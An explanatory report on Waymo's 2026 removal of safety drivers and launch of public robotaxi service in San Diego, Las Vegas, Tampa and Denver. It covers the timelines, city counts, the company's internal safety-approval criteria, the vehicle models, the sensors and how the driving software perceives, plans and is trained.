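# Waymo's 2026 driverless expansion to San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver

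## What Waymo announced in July 2026 and what followed

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are software-driven cars that carry paying passengers. It began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020. By May 2026 it had roughly 4,000 vehicles in service in the United States, according to regulatory filings that Quartz cited via CNBC.

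On 8 July 2026 Waymo said it would soon remove the human driver from its cars in four more cities: San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Employees would ride first, then the public. The first members of the public rode in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September and in Las Vegas on 14 September.

### The basic terms

Waymo calls its driving system the Waymo Driver, a name that covers the sensors, computer and software. The fifth and sixth generations are both in service.

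When Waymo brings this system to a new city, an autonomous specialist sits behind the wheel for the first months. The specialist, whom most newspapers call a "safety driver", is a Waymo worker who watches the road while the software drives and can take over at any moment. Driverless operation begins when Waymo sends the car out on public roads with nobody in that seat. Waymo calls this "fully autonomous" or "rider-only", though the second term is slightly misleading at the start because the first riders are Waymo's staff. This stage, before driverless cars carry the public, is the employee-only phase. Remote workers can still send advice to a driverless car in difficulty while the software keeps driving.

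Engineers would class the Waymo Driver as Level 4 on the scale published by SAE International, a vehicle industry standards body. The scale runs from 0 to 5, based on how much the human still has to do. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within set conditions, and if a part fails or the conditions change too much, it has to bring the car to a safe stop without human help. Level 5 would work the same way without the set conditions. Because the level describes the system's design, a Waymo being tested with a specialist on board is still a Level 4 car.

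Those set conditions are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, area, weather, speeds and hours for which Waymo has designed the system. A service area is the mapped zone of a city in which Waymo will pick riders up and drop them off. The two overlap but are not identical. In Dallas, for example, Waymo opened its service to everyone on 4 August 2026, before it had begun driverless testing on the city's freeways, so riders could cross town only on ordinary streets. Waymo also often adds airports after it launches in a city. In Las Vegas, it began trips to Harry Reid International Airport on 21 October, five weeks after the public launch there.

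Waymo's service areas can be small, and they usually cover only part of a city. The one in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles in October. Waymo's whole network had passed 1,400 square miles in May, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*.

### The 8 July post

In a short blog post on 8 July, *From the road* (2026), Waymo wrote that it would "soon begin driving fully autonomously, without a human specialist behind the wheel" in what it called its four latest cities. Employees would ride first, and Waymo expected to welcome the public "soon" too, but it gave no date for either step. Metzger (2026) reported a slightly firmer timeline for Denver in *No-mo drivers*, a piece for the local paper Westword. Driverless rides would start there "in a matter of weeks", ten months after Waymo arrived in the city. For Las Vegas, Waymo had already said in its *From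 the road* (2025) post of 3 November 2025 that service would start the following summer.

The July post also covered the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which Waymo was adding to its fleet. Waymo had just begun running it with the software driving and a specialist still in the seat, whereas the other cars were about to run without specialists. The post used the word "autonomously" for both stages.

Some outlets reported that driverless service had already begun in Las Vegas. In *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, published on the trade site EVwire, Alvarez (2026) wrote that Waymo had started fully driverless rides there that same day, with the other three cities to follow. *Waymo Expanding Robotaxi Service to Four More U.S. Cities* (2026), a brief CNN news service item carried by NBC Palm Springs, attributed much the same claim to the company, and Electrek was still repeating it in September.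 Waymo's blog post does not support the claim, since it uses "soon" for all four cities and does not set Las Vegas apart.

Alvarez credits a Waymo post on X, which may have been worded differently. A few cars in Las Vegas may have gone out without a specialist on 8 July, ahead of the other cities. But Waymo did not launch a public robotaxi service that day, although most people would take Alvarez's headline to mean that it did. On 13 August Waymo was still inviting football fans in Las Vegas to register interest in being among the first to ride. *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026), posted on 5 September, includes footage of a Waymo in the city with a safety driver on board. It shows that Waymo was still testing with specialists nine days before the public could ride, though it does not rule out driverless cars on other streets. If the July reports were right, Las Vegas was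 the first of the four cities to have driverless Waymos, even though it was the last to open to the public.

### From employees to the public

Over the summer, Waymo limited the rides to employees. In its short notices from those months, it did not say when these rides began in any of the four cities. If driverless operation started no earlier than 8 July, the employee-only phase lasted at most 55 days in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and at most 68 days in Las Vegas.

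Waymo began public rides in Denver on 1 September, sooner than the local press had been led to expect. *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (Metzger, 2026) had reported from a press preview on 19 August that they would begin by the end of the year.

That first public opening was limited to selected riders. In *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, Waymo said that tens of thousands of people in each city had already signed up. It would admit them gradually, notifying each person by email or through the app, and work toward opening the service to everyone. A spokesperson also told Prentzel (2026), for the Colorado Sun report *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, that rides would be offered to selected people who had downloaded the app, with others joining on a rolling basis. Electrek incorrectly reported that the service opened on a Monday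 and that anyone could now hail a ride, although the same article mentions the gradual admission. The opening was on Tuesday, September 1, and Fox Business' *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* also gives the day as Tuesday.

Las Vegas followed on Monday 14 September, about a week before the end of summer, meeting the target Waymo had set the previous November. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, a Reuters report, stated that Waymo was inviting riders and starting with a few dozen vehicles, in a city where Amazon's Zoox had begun paid robotaxi rides the month before. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, described a service area running from Boulder Junction up the Strip to Sahara Avenue, and from the edge of Spring Valley to Winchester. Herger added that this was the first Waymo fleet to consist mostly of the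 Ojai, the company's purpose-built robotaxi.

On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could download the app and hail a car. San Diego and Tampa had been invitation-only for 43 days, a short time by Waymo's recent standard, as the dates for the Texas cities show.

| City | First public riders | Open to anyone with the app |
|---|---|---|
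| Dallas | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | February 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| San Antonio | Earlier in 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| San Diego | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Tampa | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Denver | 1 September 2026 | No opening announced by the end of October |
| Las Vegas | 14 September 2026 | Still adding riders gradually on 21 October |

Waymo took about six months each in Dallas and Houston to make the same progress it made in six weeks in San Diego and Tampa, and it has not explained the difference. An invitation-only service can still carry many people. Waymo counted nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston before it opened either city to everyone. It probably uses invitations more because it has too few cars than because it doubts the software, since a few dozen vehicles in Las Vegas could not serve everyone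 who wanted a ride without very long waits. This is an inference, and Waymo may have other reasons for going slowly.

Denver and Las Vegas probably still admit riders by invitation in December 2026, but the firm evidence stops in October. When Waymo announced airport trips in Las Vegas on 21 October, it offered them to current riders and said that it would add more people over time "before opening to everyone". Waymo published no notice up to the end of October opening Denver to everyone. It announced the full openings of Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on its blog, so it would probably have announced Denver's too. No news of a general opening in either city had come to light by early December. Anyone who wants to ride in either city can check the app, but will probably face a waiting list.

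On 27 October, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of territory across five areas over the following week, including an extension of its San Diego service north to La Jolla.

### How many cities

Published counts of Waymo's cities in the autumn of 2026 range from 13 to 16. Much of the difference arises because sources count different things.

Before the expansion, Waymo served 11 cities, according to a July list in Quartz that drew on the Denver Gazette: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 on 1 September, the number Waymo itself gave that day. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) gave the same number but cautioned that Waymo serves these cities only "to some degree or another". Las Vegas followed two weeks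 later, and Loupia (2026) called it Waymo's fifteenth American city in *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur*, a report for the French technology site Clubic.

Herger, writing on the day of the Las Vegas launch, counted 16 metropolitan areas with commercial driverless service but did not list them. The count is most likely 16 rather than 15 because it splits the San Francisco Bay Area in two. Most lists treat the Bay Area as one place, called San Francisco, but US government statistics treat San Jose as a separate metropolitan area.

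A count of 13 makes sense if it includes only cities where anyone can ride. Leaving Denver and Las Vegas out of the 15 cities gives 13 from 14 October onward. This assumes that anyone could already ride in the eight older cities other than the Texas cities that opened late: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix and San Francisco.

Waymo's July post did not distinguish between cities open to everyone and cities where only some members of the public could ride. It described a network of "over 10 cities" where anyone could download an app and hail a driverless car. But Waymo's later notices show that Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were not open to everyone in July, so at most eight of the eleven cities fitted that description. The larger number is correct only as a count of cities where at least some members of the public could ride.

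Herger describes the Las Vegas service area as ending at Sahara Avenue, roughly where the City of Las Vegas begins. The Strip and the communities around it lie to the south, in unincorporated Clark County, so Waymo's Las Vegas launch was almost entirely outside the city limits.

The most useful count is 15 US cities, which includes every city where members of the public, invited or not, ride in Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo's own figure of 14 uses the same method, and the company's notices through the end of October add no other cities.

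## How Waymo removes the human driver in a new city

Waymo follows much the same order in every new city. Its workers first drive the cars by hand while the sensors record the streets. The cars then spend months with a specialist at the wheel. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), written for the company, describes the driving stages, and Waymo's later safety papers build on it.

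Waymo has published a good deal about how it decides to remove the specialist, but very little about the criteria a city must meet to move between the other stages.

### Mapping and driving with a specialist

In San Diego, the local news site SanDiegoVille reported Waymo cars mapping routes in Little Italy, Hillcrest, Balboa Park and other neighborhoods during 2025. In Denver, Waymo started on 2 September 2025 with about a dozen cars, all with people behind the wheel, according to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025). The manual and supervised stages probably overlapped there, since *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Waymo began both testing and collecting 3D data of the streets that month. A bystander could not have told the two stages apart because both have a person in the driver's seat.

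To move on to supervised driving, Waymo presumably needs a map that its software can use and clearance for that software from its own safety staff. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo reviews everything it does on public roads, including driving with a specialist, but reviews driverless operation most closely.

Because the specialist takes over to prevent crashes, test drives don't always show whether the software would have avoided them on its own. Waymo tries to find out with counterfactual simulation. Engineers take the log of the drive up to the takeover and simulate the next few seconds with the software still in control, using a model of human behavior to predict how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted. If the simulated car hits something, the engineers estimate how badly anyone would have been hurt. Waymo uses the real and simulated crashes to predict the crash rate of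 a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and compares that rate with a human benchmark.

Predicting other people's reactions is the weakest part of the simulation, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions are fairly uncertain. The car's own behavior is easier to check. For example, Waymo can brake hard on a closed course and see whether the simulator gives the same result. It also replays old logs with new software, which covers far more miles but is less credible because the new software never drove the real car.

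Even so, testing in one city doesn't produce enough miles to show whether the cars are safe. A dozen cars each covering 100 miles a day for ten months would drive about 360,000 miles. In September 2026 Waymo claimed 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over 270 million miles, a reduction of 82%. That implies a human rate of about 3.8 such crashes per million miles, or one or two in 360,000 miles. Human drivers would have no such crashes over that distance about a quarter of the time, so the absence of any in Denver would have proved little by itself. Waymo had to rely on its driving elsewhere, and on the assumption that its software would do about as well in Denver as in Phoenix.

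### Looking for local differences

Waymo uses the supervised miles to check that assumption. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares the system's driving in each new city with "a proven baseline", looks for anything peculiar to that city, and adjusts the software where needed. The changes go out in regular software releases, so a fix for one city can reach the others.

A local difference can involve conditions the software has already seen. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, gives the example of rain. Waymo may approve the system for rain up to a certain intensity everywhere, but the remaining risk differs if one city gets much more of it than another. Snow in Denver is the obvious case among the four new cities.

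Waymo also does non-software work, such as teaching local firefighters and police how to deal with a driverless car. If Waymo finds a problem with the driving, the specialist stays in the car. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo delays the next step until it has dealt with the critical issues. Waymo does not publish the baseline, how close a new city has to come to it, or which local differences it has found.

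### The decision to take the specialist out

Waymo sets itself the standard of "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from industry standards and US regulation. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and it is unreasonable when society would not accept it in that context. The standard allows for some crashes, so its strictness depends largely on how much risk Waymo treats as acceptable.

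In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo staff sort the hazards into three groups:

- Architectural hazards come from the vehicle, sensors and computer, such as a brake or camera failing.
- Behavioral hazards come from the driving itself, such as misjudging a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the fleet, including remote assistance, maintenance and passengers.

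Waymo then judges each release against twelve acceptance criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues published in 2025. A release is a particular software version on a particular vehicle for a particular use.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | What could fail or be misused, how likely that is, and the worst plausible harm |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do |
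| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable test for each requirement, and how risky any failures are |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the software handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an alert driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop badly, crawl, or need someone to retrieve them |
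| Rules of the road | How often the software complies with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | How it handles the situations most likely to injure someone badly, and how fast new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every relevant bug, rating each by its worst plausible result |
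| Risk management | Whether staff are resolving, on time, any risk still above "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring on the road can catch new dangers and suspend service if necessary |

Some of these indicators measure driving, and others track whether staff have finished a process. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine so many different risks into one number, so senior staff weigh the results together. Failing one indicator therefore does not usually stop a launch, but a single event can. Favarò and colleagues write in a footnote that this has blocked an entire deployment in the past and restricted one that was already running, but they do not say what happened or where.

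Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which in 2020 consisted of executives from Waymo's safety, engineering and product teams, makes the decision and is accountable for it. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which should make it harder to relax them for a release that Waymo is keen to launch.

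The board can exclude difficult conditions, such as dense fog, from its approval. It also caps the miles the fleet may drive, divides those miles among the cities, and sets how fast the release spreads through the fleet. A city with more uncertainty can start with fewer miles, so there are fewer chances to crash if the predictions are wrong.

Most of the numbers are missing from the published account. Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and they give one threshold only as "X%". They refer readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets. Waymo has not published the mileage caps, the reports or the board's reasoning for any of the four cities. The 2023 paper describes how Waymo builds its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the service is safe enough, but the safety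 case itself remains private.

### What employees add

On 8 July 2026, The Colorado Sun reported that employee rides were beginning in Denver and that Waymo would not say how many employees it had there. CleanTechnica (2026) suggested that Waymo might send people out to ride in cities where it has no office. Alvarez described the riders as Alphabet employees, a much larger pool that would include Google's staff.

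Waymo can use empty cars to check how well the software drives, whether it gets stuck, and whether remote assistance works. In August, Chuang saw cars in Denver frequently running with no one inside. But an empty car does not have to stop where a passenger can reach it, wait for a seat belt, or respond when someone wants to get out early, and no one is aboard to report harsh braking. Passengers can also leave a door open, with no driver there to close it.

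Testing with employee riders mattered more than usual in 2026 because much of the new fleet was a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) describes its elevator-like doors, low step and three large screens, all of which people need to try. Employees had been taking driverless trips in the Ojai for months before Waymo invited the first public riders that spring.

Employees are also convenient test subjects because any of them can report a safety concern through an established Waymo process, and they have a reason to do so. They are less representative of the public because they know roughly how the car should behave and probably want it to succeed, unlike, for example, a tourist leaving a casino.

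Waymo has published no separate test for moving from employee riders to the public. It monitors the cars to see whether they perform as the review predicted. If they do worse, engineers on call around the clock can restrict some or all of the fleet, according to Webb and colleagues. Waymo could also put specialists back in the cars.

### Invited riders and open service

Inviting riders gives Waymo more trips, at more hours of the day, from people who have never seen the car before. In *Ready to Ride* (2026), its post on the launch in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, Waymo said it was inviting people on a rolling basis "to ensure a seamless experience". Rolling invitations are consistent with the likely shortage of cars. They would also be an easy way to stay under the Safety Board's mileage cap, although Waymo has not said it uses them for this.

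To open the service to everyone, Waymo needs enough cars and support staff to meet demand. Its reviews continue after that, and Waymo explained in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

### How long the four cities took

Denver's timeline is the best documented. Waymo arrived on 2 September 2025 and began driverless rides for employees a little over ten months later, between 8 July and about 20 July 2026. The later limit comes from Chuang, who wrote on 21 August that the rides had been going on for more than a month. Only employees could take driverless rides for the next six to eight weeks.

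Waymo's arrival in the other cities is harder to date. SanDiegoVille puts the first supervised tests in San Diego in early 2025, but Waymo called this a visit and didn't announce a launch there until 3 November 2025. It announced Las Vegas the same day and had tested there "over several years", according to Future Transport News. For Tampa, the only evidence is a sighting that CleanTechnica dated to about two months before the July post, and the cars may have been there for much longer. Alvarez wrote that Waymo laid out the four-city plan in December 2025, which is too late for the other three cities but could be right for Tampa.

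The table takes 8 July as the earliest possible start of driverless operation and the first day of public rides as the latest.

| City | Starting point | From there to driverless | Driverless to first public riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Arrival, 2 September 2025 | 10.2 to 10.6 months | 6 to 8 weeks |
| San Diego | First tests, early 2025 | At least 15 months | At most 8 weeks |
| San Diego | Launch plan, 3 November 2025 | 8 to 10 months | At most 8 weeks |
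| Las Vegas | Launch plan, 3 November 2025 | 8 to 10 months | At most 10 weeks |
| Tampa | Sighting, about May 2026 | 2 to 4 months, but the arrival may be earlier | At most 8 weeks |

### Whether new launches are getting faster

Waymo has argued for years that it is building one general driver that it can move from city to city. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov made this argument in *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022), when driverless rides for employees began in San Francisco. By November 2025, Waymo was calling removing the human driver "routine" and said that local differences were "becoming fewer with every city". CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026) noted that this is close to what Tesla has long claimed for its own system, while Waymo had a reputation for tailoring its service to each city.

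The early launches were slower. In the Phoenix area, members of the public began riding with specialists on board in 2017, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020. In early 2020, only 5 to 10% of its weekly rides there were driverless. In San Francisco, selected members of the public rode with specialists for six months before the first driverless employee trips in March 2022. Waymo did not open its service there to everyone until June 2024, partly because it was waiting for state permits.

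Waymo has since dropped the stage it used in Phoenix and San Francisco, where members of the public could ride while a specialist was still in the car. In the four new cities, the public had to wait until no one was in the driver's seat. This saves time and suggests that Waymo now believes it can learn what it needs about passengers from its own staff.

The evidence for faster launches since then is weaker. Waymo removed the specialists in Miami on 18 November 2025, as Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*, and planned to do the same in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando over the following weeks. Public rides began in those four cities on 24 February 2026, at most 14 weeks after driverless operation started. In Denver, the wait was six to eight weeks. But if Waymo did not remove the specialists in Dallas until late December, the wait there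 was only about nine weeks, hardly longer than Denver's.

The wait between the first invitations and open service is an even worse measure of the software. Waymo took its first riders in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio on the same day, but opened the service to everyone after 161, 177 and 232 days respectively. Fleet size, airport access and local demand could all cause such differences.

The best test of the claim would be the time from arrival to driverless operation, because Waymo looks for local differences during that period. So far, this test gives the claim little support. Denver took ten months, and San Diego took longer if the count starts with the first tests. But Waymo needed a winter in Denver and was introducing a new vehicle at the same time, and it may also have held the cars back for reasons unrelated to their driving. Dates alone cannot separate these causes. A count of the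 local problems found in each city, and of how long each took to fix, would be much better evidence, but Waymo has not published one.

The July announcement is better evidence for the general driver. Waymo prepared to remove the specialists in four very different cities at about the same time, which would be a struggle if each city needed its own software. One system therefore seems to work across cities, but the evidence only partly shows that each launch is faster than the last.

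### Who checks Waymo's judgment

Waymo itself chooses the criteria, sets the targets, runs the tests and decides whether to remove the driver, and its executives have strong commercial reasons to expand. Outsiders cannot see how narrowly a release passed. Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that safety cases in general are prone to confirmation bias, since a company can assemble favorable evidence after it has made up its mind.

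Waymo's reply is partly that the people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the safety methods, and that another internal reviewer checks for bias. The company also compares its predictions with what happens on the road and publishes crash data that outsiders can examine. These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved in the decision works for Waymo, and the crash data are available only after the cars are on the road.

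In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programs. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff, and found that the program met an international standard and an industry consortium's guidance. For remote assistance, they also spent several days watching the operation. TÜV SÜD had earlier evaluated Waymo's program for first responders.

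The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows the process it describes, but Waymo says it covered methods and procedures. It did not test the cars' driving, and it came eight months before the July announcement, so it could not have approved removing specialists in any of the four cities. Following a sound process also does not guarantee that a company sets its targets high enough.

Waymo has preferred, at least at first, to judge for itself whether its cars are safe enough to drive without a human. In 2021 it proposed to the US Department of Transportation that regulation should start with companies certifying their own safety cases. States can add checks, and in California Waymo sent the utilities commission an updated passenger safety plan. Researchers are also developing tests that do not depend on a company's internal review. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment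 of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), by Liu, Boyd and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, proposes a way to assess how an autonomous vehicle drives before its developer deploys it widely. Waymo did not mention any outside driving test in its posts about the four cities.

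## The cars and the driving system

Waymo's Safety Board approves a software version for a particular vehicle model, and the model varies among the four new cities. In Tampa, the public rides in the Jaguar I-PACE, the white electric SUV that Waymo uses in its older cities. In Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas, Waymo uses mainly or only the Ojai, a boxy, pale blue van.

### Three vehicles

| Vehicle | Origin | Waymo Driver | Use in the four cities |
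|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar I-PACE | Jaguar electric SUV | Fifth generation | Public rides in Tampa |
| Ojai | Electric van that Geely's Zeekr brand builds in China | Sixth generation | Public rides in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas |
| Hyundai IONIQ 5 | Electric car that Hyundai builds in Georgia | Sixth generation | No public rides by September 2026 |

*Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (Axios, 1 September 2026) reported that Denver and San Diego would be the first places where Waymo used only the Ojai. Two weeks later, Herger contradicted this by describing Las Vegas as the first fleet made up mainly of Ojais. Axios is more likely to be right because it reported earlier and specified each city's vehicle, so Las Vegas was probably the third such fleet.

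Waymo began testing in Denver with Jaguars and added the Ojai vans months later, according to Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* Some of its early experience in the city therefore came from a vehicle that the public there does not ride in.

Zeekr supplies the Ojai as a stripped-down vehicle, and Waymo adds the sensors, computer and communications equipment in Arizona. Waymo said in May that the van has a flat floor, braille labels, screen-reader support and a handle built into the seat for people who need help getting in. Waymo first offered free rides in the Ojai to selected people in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 300 Ojais in commercial service when it opened them to all riders in those cities.

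The IONIQ 5 is a test of whether Waymo can move the same driving system to another vehicle. Its sensors sit in different places, and it brakes and turns differently. Waymo says the supervised driving that began in July is meant to help validate the system for driverless use.

### What the sensors measure

The sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and detecting the reflections, and a radar does much the same with radio waves. Waymo (2024) said that the sensors together give overlapping views all around the vehicle, up to 500 meters away.

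| Sensor | Fifth generation | Sixth generation | What it measures | Where it struggles | What can cover for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 29 | 13 | Color, writing and appearance | Darkness, glare, dirt or water on the lens | Lidar and radar can still detect objects |
| Lidar | 5 | 4 | Distance and 3D shape, day or night | Heavy rain, snow, road spray and very reflective signs | Radar in bad weather, cameras for color and writing |
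| Radar | 6 | 6 | Distance and speed in most weather | Fine detail and writing | Lidar for shape, cameras for identifying the object |

The fifth-generation camera and lidar counts come from Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Electrek gives the same two counts but reports that Waymo also reduced the number of radars. That is probably a mistake, because Electrek's figure of 42% fewer sensors fits a drop from 40 sensors to 23, with six radars in both generations.

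Waymo could remove more than half the cameras because each new one captures more detail. In February, Waymo (2026) described a 17-megapixel camera that replaces several 5- or 8-megapixel ones. Waymo also moved more of the processing onto its own chips. Short-range lidars around the vehicle add exact distances to the camera images, which matters most near cyclists, pedestrians and opening car doors.

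The system also has external microphones, which Waymo calls EARs ("external audio receivers"). They pick up sirens and railroad crossings, and can often detect a siren's direction before the emergency vehicle is in view. Waymo places them around the roof dome to reduce wind noise, which interferes with them at high speed.

The sensors can only partly compensate for one another. If glare blinds a camera, lidar can still detect a pedestrian, but neither lidar nor radar can detect whether a traffic light is red. Ice or slush can also block several sensors at once, so the cleaning systems are important.

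### From sensor data to steering

An unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. The car has to judge a gap between vehicles whose drivers may speed up, slow down or turn. Waymo has not published a worked example, so the speeds and distances here are invented. The stages come mostly from Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

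Say an Ojai is waiting to turn left at an intersection in Denver. An oncoming car is traveling at 40 miles an hour. A pedestrian is standing beside the crosswalk the Ojai must cross, and a delivery truck blocks part of the view.

**Perception.** A neural network called the sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It matches lidar distances to camera pixels to locate cars, trucks and pedestrians in three dimensions. Waymo's slides for a 2026 machine learning conference also list the vehicle's own recent history among the Waymo model's inputs.

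The encoder produces a list of objects and embeddings, which are sets of numbers that describe the scene in a form the network has learned. In older systems, programmers chose a few facts to record about each object, such as its type and speed. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that Waymo's embeddings may resemble those in a 2024 Waymo research paper, where the numbers for a pedestrian might capture the position of the head, arms and legs. In the left turn, these details could help show whether the pedestrian is about to step into the road.

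A slower vision-language model (VLM), which handles both images and text, works alongside the encoder. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, and it interprets the whole scene from the camera images. If a police officer is directing traffic, or a vehicle is on fire in the street the Ojai is about to enter, the VLM can alert the rest of the system even though the lane itself looks clear. It may add little on a routine turn. Waymo does not let the VLM control the car alone because it reacts too slowly and judges space poorly.

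**Prediction and planning.** A third network, the world decoder, uses the results from both models to predict what other road users will do and to produce trajectories for the Ojai. A trajectory sets out where the car should be at each moment, so it covers speed as well as direction.

At 40 miles an hour, the oncoming car travels about 18 meters a second. If it is 90 meters away, it will arrive in five seconds, so the Ojai should wait if it needs six seconds to clear the lane. If the car is 200 meters away, the Ojai has about 11 seconds and can probably go. These estimates assume that the other driver keeps a steady speed, so the network also has to predict whether the driver will do so.

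None of the sensors can reliably detect a car hidden behind a truck. Their range is more than enough, since a car 500 meters away at about 40 mph would take 28 seconds to arrive. When a truck blocks the view, the safest plan is for the Waymo car to wait, or to edge forward until more of the lane is visible.

Before the Ojai follows a trajectory, a separate layer of onboard software checks it against physical limits and traffic law. This layer should block the planned turn if it risks a collision with the oncoming car. If the trajectory is acceptable, the Ojai converts it into steering, braking and acceleration. It keeps updating the plan during the turn, so it can stop if the pedestrian steps out.

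The separate check is one of the main differences between Waymo's design and a single network that goes directly from images to steering. Engineers can also test each part separately, for example by checking whether the encoder found every pedestrian in a recording. Waymo describes the checking layer as "AI-based", so it is more complicated than a short list of fixed rules. Waymo has not published how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how often it wrongly accepts one, or what the car does after a rejection.

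### Training and simulated worlds

Waymo's networks learn largely from recorded driving, rather than from a rule written for every situation. During training, the world decoder predicts what to do in a real situation, and the training software compares that prediction with what happened. The software then adjusts the decoder and the two models that feed it. Engineers call this end-to-end training because the corrections pass through the whole system, even though it has separate parts.

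The best models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate large "teacher" models, a technique known as distillation. The student models run fast enough to drive the car. Waymo also uses teacher and student models for its simulator and for the Critic, a model that searches road and simulation data for bad driving.

Simulation lets Waymo try the same left turn many times. As in the counterfactual tests of specialists' takeovers, the other road users have to react to what the Ojai does. In a closed-loop simulation, an oncoming driver can brake or swerve when the Ojai turns, rather than carrying on as if it were still waiting, as would happen in a plain replay. Waymo can also train the Ojai's driving system by reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards good driving and penalizes bad driving.

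In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated scenes. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, move other road users, or change the weather by describing it in words. They could add a cyclist behind the truck in the left-turn scene, then run it again at dusk in the rain.

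An older method reconstructs a scene from images recorded on a drive, but it works badly when the simulated car moves far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded what was there. The World Model can fill in the missing parts. It can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulated sensor data and generate events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

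Predicting how other people will react is an older problem that more realistic pictures do not solve. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, the Ojai could learn to accept gaps that are too small. Waymo can use its real driving to find such errors, and its driverless miles now far exceed its manually driven ones. The company also feeds the bad driving it finds on the road back into training.

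Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against the system "grading its own homework", but it also says that the driver, simulator and Critic all come from the same model, the Waymo Foundation Model. A mistake in that model could affect all three. For example, if the model has learned the wrong pattern for how cyclists behave at left turns, the simulator could generate that wrong behavior and the Critic could miss the error. Human review and real crash data are more independent checks.

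### What the stored map adds

Waymo's map of a city includes lane markings, stop signs and crosswalks. At the Denver intersection, the map could indicate where the Ojai should stop and which lane it should enter, even if the truck hides the paint. It could also indicate where to expect a traffic light, so the software could recognize that it had not detected one.

Waymo describes the map as a "prior", meaning information the system has before it receives sensor data. The car uses the map alongside that data. Having the map leaves more of the onboard computer's capacity for things that move or have changed. Waymo also says maps speed up its validation in a new city.

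If a road crew closes a left-turn lane overnight, the stored map still shows the lane as open, but the car's cameras and lidar detect the cones. The world decoder produces its own map from current data, so the system can plan around the closure. If the system cannot find a way through, a remote worker may be able to advise it. Waymo then updates the stored map for the rest of the fleet.

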